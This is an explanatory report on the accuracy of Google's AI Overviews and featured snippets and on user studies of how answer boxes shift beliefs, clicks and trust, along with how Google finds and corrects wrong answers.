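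The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI published in 2024. A typical question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Webb (2026) describes the test in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. Oumi's software typed each question into Google and tried again if no overview appeared. It took a screenshot, converted it to text and collected the passages that the overview's links pointed to. OpenAI's model GPT-5 compared the answer with SimpleQA's reference answer. Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, judged whether the passages supported each statement in the overview. People then checked a small sample of the judgements.

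GPT-5 graded only the answer to the question asked, so an overview that gave the right year but added a false detail still counted as correct. Some wrong answers came from poor sources. Google said the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987 instead of 1986, citing a Facebook page with no date, an inexact travel blog and a Wikipedia article that gave both years. Google introduced other errors when writing the answer. When asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma had entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, it linked to the organisation's list, which included him, but wrote that there was no record of his induction.

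The figures for support rest on fewer searches than the headline suggests. Webb's breakdown for February covers 1,609 questions, because Oumi analysed an overview only if it could locate every passage the overview cited. Only 158 questions passed that test in both rounds:

| Type of answer | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
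| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

The newspaper's 37% and 56% match the middle row, which gives shares of all answers. The newspaper described them as shares of the correct answers, but those would be about 42% and 60%, and support fell on either calculation.

The evidence that accuracy rose is weaker. Among the 158 shared questions, the number of incorrect answers fell by about eight, which could be partly chance. The rise from 85% to 91% is probably based on many more answers, but Google may not have shown overviews for the same questions in both rounds. Which questions are included can affect the score, as the 158 shared questions produced higher scores (89% and 94%) than the full rounds did. Still, accuracy rose in both comparisons, so a real improvement is more likely than not.

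### Google's objections

Google replied that the test used one AI to grade another, relied on an old benchmark full of errors, and did not reflect what people search for. The blog Awesome Capital (2026) reposted the statement from the *New York Post*.

The complaint about AI grading is a weak objection to the 85% and 91% figures, because it is easy to decide whether "1987" matches "1986". In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, the paper that introduced SimpleQA, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) read 300 answers graded by a model and disagreed with two of the grades. Google's own researchers also use a model to grade answers in their revised version of the benchmark.

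The complaint is fairer for judgments of support. Webb reports very few mistakes by the judge, but the hand check covered only 25 overviews. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) compared an earlier, public version of HallOumi with human readers on 100 statements. The readers marked 67 as supported and the model marked 54. HallOumi++ may be better, but Oumi gave it only the linked passages, so it would have counted a fact stated elsewhere on the same page as unsupported. This may be one reason Oumi found a third of claims unsupported, while Xu and colleagues, who checked whole pages, found 11.0%.

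SimpleQA does contain errors, and Google's case here is better than Oumi allowed. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions, examined the mismatches by hand and estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty. Most of the faults were ambiguous wording, conflicting sources or more than one right answer. For *SimpleQA Verified*, Google's cleaned version, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) checked the sources behind 1,218 of the questions and discarded 145, or 12%, mostly because the answers were ambiguous or in conflict. However, they had already favoured questions that leading models got wrong, which raised the share of faulty ones, because a correct answer is marked wrong when the reference answer is wrong. The share for the whole benchmark is probably between 3% and 12%.

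Webb replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about 3%. But Haas and colleagues made the cleaned version harder again before releasing it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 54.0 to 58.4 as they removed or corrected faulty questions, then fell to 55.6 when they removed the easiest ones. The similar final scores therefore don't show the effect of fixing the faulty questions, which was about four points. If faulty reference answers lowered AI Overviews' score by three to five points in February, its true score was between 94% and 96%.

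Google is also right that these are not typical searches. Wei and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong, and 119 of the questions are about when Colombian municipalities were founded. The obscurity of the questions, taken alone, should make AI Overviews look worse on this test than they are in everyday use.

In other ways the test was easy for AI Overviews. Every SimpleQA question has a single answer that does not change over time, and the people who built the set found that answer on at least two websites. So it has no data voids like the question about eating rocks, no false premises like the Snoopy query, and no requests for advice like the one Google answered by recommending glue. A score of 91% or 95% does not measure how often AI Overviews fail on those kinds of questions.

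### Turning a percentage into errors per hour

The *New York Times* multiplied Oumi's error rate by Google's traffic and reported "tens of millions of erroneous answers every hour". Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour. Oumi's 9% error rate would give 51 million wrong answers an hour, but only if every search showed an AI Overview. TechSpot reported 57 million because it rounded the error rate up to 10%. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gave a figure of up to 225 billion a year, or about 26 million an hour, which is consistent with half of all searches showing an overview.

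Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) reported two estimates of how often overviews appear, 43% from Similarweb and 48% from Semrush, another data firm. The table applies Oumi's 9% error rate to both estimates and to two of the rates given earlier.

| Share of searches with an overview | Where the share comes from | Wrong answers an hour |
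|---|---|---|
| 100% | Implied by the 51 million figure | 51 million |
| 67% | Aral and colleagues, US queries, 2025 | 34 million |
| 48% | Semrush, July 2026 | 25 million |
| 43% | Similarweb, July 2026 | 22 million |
| 13.7% | Xu and colleagues, trending US queries, spring 2026 | 7 million |

These figures are all estimates that apply an error rate from obscure trivia questions to overviews on every other kind of query. Researchers also chose the lists of queries behind the 67% and 13.7%, and neither list reflects how often people type each query. If the error rate in everyday use were 3%, the figure in the bottom row would fall to about 2 million. A real count would require checking the answers to a random sample of actual searches, and only Google has those searches.

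### Health answers in September 2026

A later test shows how much the result depends on how an error is defined. In mid-September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which doctors wrote a separate marking scheme for each question. An answer might gain seven points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, or lose eight for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. AI Overviews appeared for 96.4% of the questions. The language model GPT-4.1 marked the answers, and on a sample it agreed with doctors slightly more often than the doctors agreed with each other.

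The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy, and 89% of the points they lost were for omissions. False statements accounted for the rest, roughly five of every hundred available points. A general check for factual errors applied to 861 of the overviews, and 93.4% of those passed.

The overviews did worse when the marking scheme included a specific mistake to avoid, such as checking blood levels only every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Of the 2,065 overviews marked this way, 22.2% made at least one of the inaccurate or potentially harmful claims that the doctors had listed. Agnoli and colleagues found such claims in 28% of the overviews that had passed the general check. The overviews did better on emergencies, telling the user to seek care with suitable urgency in 94.9% of 413 cases and failing to do so in about 21.

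The 22.2% is not directly comparable with Google's one in 7 million, although both figures concern potentially harmful content. Google counted breaches of its own policies across all subjects in 2024, while the doctors picked questions where they could foresee a dangerous mistake. The HealthBench questions were also long, averaging 44 words, although restricting the analysis to shorter ones did not change the main conclusions. The marking schemes suit chatbots' longer replies, which probably reduced the overviews' completeness score (21.6%).

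Overviews without sources scored about the same for accuracy and completeness as those with sources, and better-supported overviews were no more accurate.

### Comparing AI Overviews with snippets and links

Stone Temple's 97.4% and Oumi's 91% come from tests with different questions and grading standards, so the gap between them doesn't establish that Google's answers became less accurate. Stone Temple asked about everyday facts, while Oumi used SimpleQA questions, which at least one AI model had already got wrong. A system could score 99% on the first set and 91% on the second, beating the old snippets on both, and comparing 97.4% with 91% would still suggest a decline. Stone Temple also required a complete and direct answer, whereas Oumi required only that the correct answer appear. Scores can differ by as much between devices. On Stone Temple's 5,000 questions, Google's own speaker scored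 90.6%, nearly seven points below Google search.

The two tests also treat abstention differently. In 2017 Google gave no direct answer to a quarter of Stone Temple's questions. It answered 72.4% of all the questions correctly and 1.9% incorrectly or incompletely. Suppose AI Overviews answered 95% of the same questions and got 94% of those right. They would then answer 89.3% of all the questions correctly and 5.7% incorrectly, three times as many errors as Google made in 2017. Under the decision rule from earlier, where b is the value of a right answer and c is the harm from a wrong one, the overviews would be the better system only if c were less than about 4.5b. For film trivia c is far below that threshold, but for medicine doses it is above it.

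The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* pointed out that Oumi did not test whether users would be better off with the ordinary results. Web pages contain mistakes too, and someone who opens the first link may get the wrong year for the Bob Marley Museum. Agnoli and colleagues compared the overviews' sources with the top five links and found the overviews' sources slightly worse on four of six measures of quality, but they did not grade the answers in those links.

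A matched test would start with a random sample of real searches, with each query appearing in proportion to how often people type it. For each query, researchers would save the AI Overview, any featured snippet and the top few links at the same moment, and record when Google showed no answer box. Graders would compare each answer with a reference answer fixed beforehand, without knowing which system had produced it, and mark it as correct, incomplete, wrong or dangerous. About 1,500 graded answers of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 97% and 95% accuracy. Detecting differences in rare but dangerous errors would require far larger samples, or a separate set of risky questions like the doctors'.

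Hu and colleagues have already saved both AI Overviews and featured snippets for 322 questions about pregnancy and baby care, and medical experts could grade those pairs. But a new test could only compare AI Overviews with today's snippets, on the queries where Google still shows them. To find out whether accuracy has risen or fallen since 2017, researchers would need old results pages for a representative set of queries. Google may have those pages, and its claim that the two features are "on par" implies that it has already graded both on some set of questions.

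## What an answer at the top of the page does to users' beliefs

A wrong answer does harm only if someone believes it, so the harm from answer boxes depends on how people use them as well as how often they are wrong. Suppose a woman wonders whether traction, a treatment that stretches the spine, helps with low back pain. The medical evidence suggests it doesn't, but the answer at the top of the results page is yes.

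Researchers can measure a user's reaction to an answer in four ways. They can ask how much she trusts it, find out whether she has changed her mind, check whether her own final answer is right, or record whether she opened the source. The results often differ. A user who reads a wrong answer in favor of traction might say that she doesn't much trust search engines and still come away believing that traction works. The same change of mind would have helped her if the answer had been right.

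### Wrong snippets and medical questions

Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler (2022), in *Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users' Credibility Judgements*, asked 96 people in the UK about traction and three other treatments: antioxidants for reduced female fertility, sealants for tooth decay and melatonin for jet lag. They took the right answers from Cochrane reviews, which pool the evidence from medical studies. Participants answered each question, looked at a page of search results and answered again. Each participant saw one page with ten ordinary results and three pages with a featured snippet above nine ordinary results. The snippet was right on one page, wrong on another and gave the opposite of the participant's first answer on the third.

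| Snippet on the page | Right before | Right after | Switched from right to wrong | Switched from wrong to right | Effect size (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8% | 65.6% | 14 people | 10 people | −0.08 |
| Right | 60.4% | 75.0% | 10 people | 24 people | 0.21 |
| Wrong | 62.5% | 32.3% | 33 people | 4 people | −0.39 |
| Opposite of first answer | 60.4% | 54.2% | 29 people | 23 people | −0.06 |

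The numbers of people who switched are calculated from the percentages and effect sizes that Bink and colleagues published. The effect size g is the share of switchers who moved in the more common direction, minus one half, and it is given a minus sign if that direction was towards the wrong answer. After seeing the wrong snippet, 33 of the 37 switchers (89%) gave up a right answer, so g is −0.39. If all 37 had done so, g would have been −0.5.

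Snippets that contradicted people's first answers changed more minds than any others. With them, 52 of the 96 participants switched, compared with 24 when there was no snippet. Half of those who had started with the right answer abandoned it. The snippets also pushed people who had been wrong towards the right answer, and the two effects nearly cancelled out, so g is close to zero, which makes these snippets look harmless.

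The paper's significance tests appear to count each participant ten times, once for every result on the page, which overstates the certainty of the findings. With each person counted once, the harm from the wrong snippet is still far too large to be due to chance. The benefit from the right snippet is probably real (p ≈ 0.03). The small falls in accuracy on the other two pages could easily be due to chance.

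Participants also rated each result's credibility on an 11-point scale. Featured snippets averaged 7.8, and the top ordinary result on the page without a snippet averaged 6.5. Wrong snippets scored higher than right ones, 8.5 to 6.8. The researchers used only one right and one wrong passage for each question, so this difference may have more to do with the particular passages than with any general attraction to falsehood.

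Average confidence rose to 4.89 out of 7 whether people saw the right snippet or the wrong one, so confidence did not indicate accuracy. After seeing the wrong snippet, 80% of people who had initially been unsure gave the wrong answer, compared with 44% of those who had been confident. This is worrying for a search engine, since people often search because they are unsure.

The experiment probably overstates how much one wrong snippet affects people's beliefs in ordinary life. The researchers chose questions that most people in a small pilot survey couldn't answer, and participants couldn't open any of the pages. Someone with a bad back might also read more carefully than a paid participant.

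### Opinions and the reasons for them

*Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes* (Bink, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) reports a second experiment, in which participants could open the pages. It covered three questions with no agreed answer: whether obesity is a disease, whether intellectual property rights should exist and whether students should have to wear school uniforms. The 182 participants had mild views or none on the topic they were given.

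For each topic, the researchers picked two pages in favour and two against. All four appeared on every results page, and only the one featured at the top varied. Everyone had access to the same arguments, so any difference between the groups came from prominence.

On a scale from −3 to 3, people who saw a snippet in favour moved 0.55 points towards agreeing, and people who saw one against moved 0.28 points the other way. The gap of 0.83 points is 0.70 standard deviations of the changes, which is fairly large for a single paragraph. But most people adjusted their views without reversing them. Among those who saw a snippet arguing against their initial leaning, only 14% moved to the snippet's side.

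Some participants also adopted the snippet's reasoning. The researchers sorted arguments into seven kinds, such as moral, economic and practical. A moral argument against uniforms, for instance, is that they reinforce gender and racial divisions. Of the 99 people whose reasons could be compared and who had not already used the snippet's kind of argument, 32 (32%) used it afterwards, compared with the 14% that the researchers expected by chance.

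The 14% benchmark is weak because it assumes that all seven kinds of argument are equally common. If people already tend to make moral arguments about uniforms, many would have done so whatever the snippet contained. A better comparison would be with people who saw a different snippet on the same topic. The finding that attitudes shifted is firmer because it rests on such a comparison.

Participants' written explanations often showed careful thought rather than just copying, and one complained that the snippet did not seem to come from "a reputable source". Yet only 18% opened any result, and just over half of all clicks went to the featured page. If Google's reptile snippets worked in the same way, two people with no strong feelings about pet lizards could have formed opposite opinions because one had typed "good" and the other "bad".

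### When the answer is spoken

In both experiments, nine other results were visible below the snippet. Users of a voice assistant don't see those results or the page layout, and they can't reread a sentence. Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* that answers from assistants and search engines could shift voting preferences by more than 65% when the answers shared the same bias. When they masked the bias with simple methods, opinions still shifted a great deal, but awareness of the bias fell almost to zero.

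Epstein, Newland and Tang tested 1,488 undecided US voters on simulated versions of Google search, X and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. In *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, they concluded that repeated exposure to similarly biased material can cause larger and larger shifts in opinion.

Undecided voters are easier to sway than most people, and in a real campaign they would hear from many other sources between questions. The experiments also measured preferences between candidates, so they do not show how often a spoken answer gives people a false belief about something like traction. A more practical worry is that spoken answers leave no record, as Epstein and colleagues point out. A listener who suspects a mistake may have nothing to show anyone else.

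### Does it matter that AI wrote the answer?

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) is the most direct comparison of snippets and AI answers. In March and April 2024, Li and Aral ran a preregistered experiment, with its plan published beforehand, on 4,927 US adults. Participants read answers to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines, and rated them on a seven-point scale for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness. Li and Aral averaged the five ratings to measure trust.

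All the answers came from Google's experimental AI search. One group saw them presented as AI answers, without links. Another group, which the paper calls "traditional search", saw the same words laid out as a featured snippet, and the researchers told them that AI had not written the text. The experiment therefore tested the effect of the label and layout.

People trusted the AI version less, but only by 0.043 points out of 7. Li and Aral checked this by repeatedly shuffling participants between groups at random, and a gap at least that large appeared in 27% of the shuffles, so it could easily be chance. The difference in willingness to share the answer with a friend was larger, at 0.141 points, and passed the same check. The paper's headline finding that people trust AI search less is therefore shaky, though they do seem slightly more reluctant to share its answers.

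Two of the nine answers, those on inflation and vaccines, contained errors. The answer on fighting inflation included measures for fighting deflation, such as cutting taxes. Inflation was also the only subject on which the AI label clearly lowered trust, perhaps because the label made some readers more alert to a mistake that others overlooked in the snippet layout. But the drop in trust in the vaccine answer was not significant, and with nine questions, the inflation result could be a coincidence.

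Trust in the AI answers also varied between groups. Graduates, technology workers and frequent users of AI rated the answers higher than other participants did. These groups may know more about the technology's faults, but they may also have had more good experiences with it.

### Links and warning colours

Li and Aral gave other groups the same AI answers with extra features. Adding links to sources raised trust by 0.091 points and willingness to share by 0.121. When the researchers replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one, it made no detectable difference to either rating. Readers would normally have to click on a bad link to notice it, so the most likely explanation is that people took the links as a sign of quality and seldom checked them.

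A fourth group saw coloured highlighting. Green meant Google had found similar content elsewhere, and orange meant it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. On average, highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points, the largest effect of any feature. Li and Aral report that it lowered trust both when people saw the two colours together and when they saw only orange.

Their figures suggest that nearly all of the drop in trust came from answers marked only in orange. These scored 0.338 points lower than answers marked in both colours. If each version made up about half of the total, the version with both colours must have scored almost the same as plain text. Readers who saw some sentences confirmed and others questioned apparently trusted the answer as a whole about as much as readers who saw plain text.

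Lower trust is appropriate when an answer is wrong. A good warning would make people doubt only the unreliable sentence and believe the rest, but Li and Aral asked only about whole answers. Aral and colleagues describe other experiments that tested people's decisions. AI search tools halved the time people needed for a task, and people were about as accurate as with ordinary search when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they relied on it too much. Highlighting the system's confidence reduced this over-reliance without slowing people down. This is better evidence for highlighting than a fall in average trust, because it shows people using the highlights to avoid mistakes.

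Li and Aral tested two other features, both of which gave people information about the answers. A general explanation of how AI search works, including its limitations, made no difference on average. Telling people that few users had found the information helpful lowered trust by 0.213 points compared with telling them that most had. The researchers had picked these percentages at random, so the figures did not reflect the quality of the answers.

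All of these effects are small on a seven-point scale, and they are averages over thousands of ratings. Links or colours are unlikely to make a trusting reader sceptical.

### AI summaries and opinions about health

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI answers change people's minds, which trust ratings do not show. They ran their preregistered study, *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, in April 2025 with 2,004 US adults and four topics: raw milk, fluoride in water, artificial sweeteners and genetically modified food.

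Each participant saw a mock results page with twelve results, of which four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. Most pages also had a summary of about 100 words at the top or in the middle. The researchers had a language model write the summaries from the same results, instructing it to mention only the benefits or only the harms. A control group saw no summary.

The summaries contained only information already on the page, but they still changed opinions. On a six-point scale, people who read summaries about benefits were 0.375 points more favourable than the control group, and people who read summaries about harms were 0.398 points less favourable. Each shift was about a quarter of a standard deviation. Summaries about harms also changed what people said they would do and which policies they would support, while summaries about benefits had no significant effect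 on either.

Whether a summary appeared mattered more than where it appeared on the page. A summary at the top influenced attitudes somewhat more than one in the middle, but had no greater influence on intentions or policy views. Benefit summaries had more effect on people who knew little about the subject, which resembles the 2022 finding that wrong snippets did the most harm to people who were unsure.

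The experiment shows how a deliberately one-sided summary can affect users' beliefs, and a typical AI Overview may be more balanced. The search results had invented web addresses, and participants could not click on the results or type their own queries. On a real results page, a familiar source such as a national health agency might have influenced them more than the summary did.

### Accuracy when the AI is wrong

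For raw milk and fluoride, Xu, Dash and colleagues measured participants' opinions, not whether their answers were correct. In *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), Bink, Risius and colleagues reused three of the four medical questions from 2022, including the one about traction, with 261 new participants. One group saw only ordinary links. A second also saw an AI Overview, which the researchers had set up to give the wrong answer whenever someone asked the medical question directly. A third saw the same overviews and had a chatbot beside the results that gave guidance on checking sources but would not answer the medical question.

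The coaching did not significantly improve people's answers. The researchers suggest that chatting took time away from exploring the results, and some participants wanted a quick answer instead of more questions. People can apparently engage with advice about checking sources without checking enough to correct a wrong belief.

*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) found a similar problem outside search. Participants answered questions about videos with help from an AI assistant. In the last round, the researchers secretly replaced it with one that gave false answers. On questions about parts the participants had not watched, their accuracy fell to around 20%, while their confidence hardly changed. They had no independent knowledge to help them notice the switch, and someone searching for an unfamiliar medical treatment is in much the same position.

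### What people do when the overview disappears

Few people open the source of an answer, though that is the most obvious way to catch an error. According to Aral and colleagues, a July 2025 analysis by the Pew Research Center found that people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% of visits without one. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used a month of browsing data from a panel of 900 people in the United States and found that they clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview in only about 1% of visits.

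Pew's comparison cannot show how much of the difference the summaries caused. Google shows summaries mostly for questions, and someone who asks a simple question may not need to visit a website even without a summary.

Agarwal and Sen solved this problem with a field experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026). They recruited 1,065 people in January 2026, fewer than the roughly 1,500 planned in the registration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*. Participants installed a browser extension and used Google as usual for two weeks. For some, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It also recorded which queries would have produced an overview, so the researchers could compare the same kinds of search with and without one.

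| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to other websites per search, queries that trigger an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click, queries that trigger an overview | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks to other websites per search, all other queries | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The overviews therefore reduced clicks by about 38%. The figures also help to interpret Pew's result. Among people who saw Google as normal, queries with an overview led to 0.25 fewer clicks than queries without one. Among people whose overviews were hidden, the gap between the same two kinds of query was only 0.05. In this sample, the overviews caused roughly four-fifths of the difference, and differences between the queries explained the rest.

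Hiding an overview at the top of the page, where it appeared more than 80% of the time, raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search. Hiding overviews lower down made no difference. But Google decides where to put them, so the searches with lower overviews may have been different kinds of queries.

Stated trust predicted behaviour poorly here too. Overviews reduced clicks more among people comfortable using AI tools, but the reduction didn't clearly differ between those who trusted AI information and those who didn't.

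Participants didn't seem to miss the overviews. After two weeks, both groups rated Google about 4 out of 5 for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it, and they trusted AI information equally. Over 95% in each group had noticed no change or were unsure. Google has reported that people with AI Overviews search more, but hiding them made no significant difference to the number of searches, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

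A third group had to use AI Mode for every search. They clicked on other websites less often and were less satisfied, but many dropped out or found ways around the restriction, so those who remained may not be typical.

Users who click less may be just as well informed. Someone who reads a correct explanation of why the sky is blue doesn't need to open three more pages. Agarwal and Sen did not test what participants had learned, so their experiment cannot show whether the extra pages corrected any mistakes. Still, if readers open a cited source in only about one visit in a hundred, they will rarely discover that a source doesn't support the overview's claim.

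### Are AI summaries more persuasive than snippets?

Opposite snippets and opposite AI summaries on health produced similar gaps in users' beliefs, relative to the scales used. The gap was 0.83 points on a scale six points wide (14% of its width) for snippets, and 0.77 points on a scale five points wide (15%) for summaries. The 2023 experiment's effect of 0.70 standard deviations for snippets can't be compared directly with the effect of about 0.25 for summaries, because the first figure compares people who saw opposite snippets, while the second compares people who saw a summary with people who saw none.

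The two effects are therefore about the same size, although the experiments differed. The snippet study excluded people with strong views, who are harder to persuade, and let participants open the pages. The AI study included people with any view and used summaries designed to be one-sided. A short, prominent answer seems to be enough to persuade people, and these results don't suggest that AI writing is especially persuasive.

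The medical experiments are also hard to compare, because participants in 2022 looked at fixed pages they could not click through, while those in 2026 typed their own queries and opened whatever they liked. No published experiment appears to have shown a wrong snippet and a wrong AI summary to the same users, or to have randomly assigned users to one or the other and then tested their knowledge. Li and Aral came closest, because their two groups read identical text and two of the answers contained errors. If they had also asked participants how governments fight inflation, they could have learned whether the label or layout made people more likely to believe the mistake.

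### Did publicised errors reduce trust?

By the summer of 2024, many people had heard about AI Overviews suggesting glue as a pizza ingredient. It is hard to tell whether this made them more careful. Li and Aral finished their experiment about six weeks before AI Overviews launched, so it provides only a baseline. Measuring a change would require asking similar people the same questions again, but the later studies used different questions.

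People trusted an answer less when made-up helpfulness ratings led them to believe that other users had found it unhelpful, which suggests that bad publicity could also reduce trust. But the ratings appeared directly below the answer, and someone reading about vaccines may not remember a news story about pizza from a month earlier.

The number of people using AI Overviews doesn't measure trust in them, since people who have lost faith in them may still use them and be influenced by them. Participants in the 2022 snippet experiment trusted snippets only mildly, rating them 4.57 out of 7 on average beforehand, yet more than half changed their answer when a snippet contradicted it.

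## How wrong answers are found and corrected

A user who believes a wrong answer has no reason to report it. Sullivan described one form of this problem in his 2017 article for Search Engine Land. Someone who asks "is obama planning a coup" may be happy to read that he is, because the answer confirms a suspicion. Sullivan wrote that the people most likely to object probably never run such a search.

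The number of complaints is a poor measure of whether an answer is wrong. Suppose 10,000 people see the coup answer, 9,000 of them already believe in the plot, and one in 200 of the others reports the mistake. Google would receive five complaints, compared with 50 if all 10,000 had been sceptics. Some complaints will also be about accurate answers, since Google lets people report a featured snippet simply because they don't like what it says. Someone convinced that vaccines cause autism could report the snippet that correctly denies it.

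People who search because they don't know the answer are also unlikely to spot a mistake. In 2025 an AI Overview implied that secondary progressive multiple sclerosis follows primary progressive multiple sclerosis, though they are separate diagnoses with different treatments. A newly diagnosed patient would probably not have known this. Staff at the MS Society, a British charity, recognised the error, but they had come across the answer only by chance, according to the Patient Information Forum's *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*. The Forum, a UK membership body for people who produce health information, compiled the report in May 2025 with the charities Marie Curie and Macmillan Cancer Support.

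### Feedback forms, raters and reporters

Sullivan's figures for 2017 imply that Google was showing about 750 million featured snippets a day, far too many for staff to check. Google relied partly on a feedback link under each one. At first the feedback form offered general choices such as "Something is wrong". In April 2017 Google introduced clearly labelled categories, including "This is misleading or inaccurate", according to Poynter (2017), a US journalism institute. As an example that readers could report, Poynter pointed to a snippet about John Hanson, an eighteenth-century politician, which Google was showing on the day of the announcement in answer to a search for the first Black US president.

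Google said it planned to use the feedback to improve its algorithms, a weaker promise than correcting each reported answer. Little public evidence shows how well the form worked. The Outline found that the snippet about MSG from a conspiracy site disappeared within five days, and Sullivan took this as a sign that feedback could work. But The Outline did not establish that anyone had reported the snippet, and snippets often changed within days without any known report.

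Paid quality raters assess results so that Google can judge its experiments and find weak areas, but their ratings do not determine where any individual page ranks. A rater who notices a false answer may therefore help improve a later version of the system while the answer itself stays up. Google used the same rating programme to test AI Overviews before launch.

Publicity often got errors corrected faster. In October 2016 Ev Williams, a co-founder of the publishing site Medium, blogged about a snippet on a Californian gun control bill, and the snippet changed within hours. That December, after a writer for the *Guardian* drew attention to the snippet calling women evil, Google intervened manually and showed only ordinary results. Such writers are useful partly because they search for answers they don't need. Sullivan searched for the Obama coup to see what Google would show, so he recognised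 the error at once. But reporters look for striking mistakes, so they are unlikely to cover ordinary ones such as a wrong oven temperature.

### Real and faked screenshots

In May 2024, most people learned of AI Overviews' errors from screenshots on social media. Google said that a "very large number" of these were fake, including some that showed dangerous answers about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression. According to Platformer's *Google's AI search setback*, many of the most viral screenshots were fake, but almost any screenshot seemed plausible once Google had recommended eating rocks.

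Google suggested that people check a screenshot by running the search themselves. But when answers vary between identical searches, failing to reproduce an error is only weak evidence that the screenshot is fake. Suppose that half of the screenshots are genuine, and that a genuine error appears in one search out of ten. If someone runs the search once and doesn't see the error, the chance that the screenshot is genuine falls only from 50% to 47%. After ten searches without the error, it is still 26%. An error in a featured snippet would normally have appeared on the first search, unless Google had already changed the snippet.

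Google was also removing answers while people were trying to check them. A spokesperson told The Verge, as quoted by beSpacific, that the company was "taking swift action" to remove overviews for certain queries. heise online's *Too much glue on the pizza and gasoline in the spaghetti* described the removals as apparently manual. Someone who failed to find an answer could not tell whether it was fake, Google had deleted it, or the model had written something else that time.

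The dispute over screenshots resumed in January 2026, when Google said that many of the *Guardian*'s examples of bad health advice were "incomplete screenshots", according to Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice*. Outsiders usually have only a screenshot, but Google can get better evidence because its form for reporting an AI Overview sends the query and the search results with the complaint.

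### Removing a featured snippet

Google removed the answer box for the question about women. It kept the box for "What happened to the dinosaurs?" but, without comment, changed the source from the fundamentalist site to the University of Illinois Extension.

Google's policies for featured snippets go further than its rules for ordinary results. Snippets on civic, historical, medical or scientific matters of public interest should not contradict well-established facts or expert consensus. Google may also remove an unsupported claim that a person or group has committed "serious malevolent acts". Together, these policies would cover the snippets about dinosaurs, Klan presidents and the Obama coup. Google last updated them in October 2022, so they may have been different when those answers appeared.

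The consensus rule doesn't cover answers that are true but irrelevant, such as the one about sundials, or questions on which experts have no consensus, such as whether reptiles make good pets. Google also has to find the snippets that break the rule. It has automatic systems for this, but according to its help page, it also uses reports from the public to find snippets it needs to take down.

Each type of repair can miss some wrong answers. If Google stops using a bad page for snippets, the fix covers every wording of the question, but another page with the same mistake can still supply the answer. If Google blocks snippets for one query, the fix covers every page, but a slightly different query may still bring up a wrong answer. Banning a whole site is the broadest repair, and it suits a site that publishes conspiracy theories but would be excessive for *Slate* or the geology company, where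 the trouble came from one article.

### How correcting an error can repeat it

A wrong answer can persist when Google changes a snippet's source but still shows a snippet for the same query. The snippet that called Obama king of the United States moved from Breitbart to Search Engine Land's report on the mistake. Few serious pages discuss who is king of the United States, so an article about Google's answer was an unusually close match for the question.

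Websites can opt out of featured snippets, so Search Engine Land could have withdrawn its page, but Google might then have replaced it with another article about the mistake. Wider news coverage of the error would have given Google more articles to choose from.

AI Overviews repeated this pattern in June 2024. Google had stopped showing overviews for the queries that had produced the glue advice, but a developer, Colin McMillen, tried "how much glue to add to pizza" and got the advice again. This time the overview drew on news coverage of the original mistake. Fortune (2024) identified the source as a Business Insider article. According to 9to5Google, The Verge confirmed the result and found a featured snippet using the same information. Ten years after the Breitbart snippet, both kinds of answer box had therefore repeated an error by drawing on a report about it. When Fortune and 9to5Google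 checked, the overview no longer appeared.

When an article repeats bad advice and calls it ridiculous, a language model should handle it better than a system that copies one sentence. The model can use the whole article and write "No, that was a widely reported mistake". In the glue case, the 2024 system had this ability but did not use it.

### The repairs of May 2024

Google said at the end of May 2024 that it had made more than a dozen technical improvements to AI Overviews. It limited satire and user posts, improved its detection of nonsensical queries, restricted overviews on queries where they had not proved helpful, and added further restrictions for health. It also said it aimed not to show overviews for hard news.

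None of the fixes Google published as examples dealt with how the model writes. For overviews that had misread a page, Google said only that it had improved its algorithms or removed answers under its policies. Its choice of examples fits its view that most errors came from odd queries and poor material. Changes to when overviews appear and which sources they use are also quicker to make and easier to test than changes to a language model.

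Google receives so many new queries every day that it makes sense to prefer broad repairs to fixes for single queries, but a broad repair works only if Google has identified the right category. The nonsense detector did not stop overviews from explaining invented sayings the following spring, and the restrictions on health did not keep overviews off medical searches for long. An analysis of 146 million results pages by the marketing-data firm Ahrefs, cited by Search Engine Journal, found overviews on 44.1% of medical queries, more than twice the overall rate.

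Google also added feedback instructions to its help page on AI Overviews, a change Search Engine Roundtable attributed to the public reaction. Users can now select a category for the problem and describe what went wrong. On the same page, Google tells people to check important information in more than one place.

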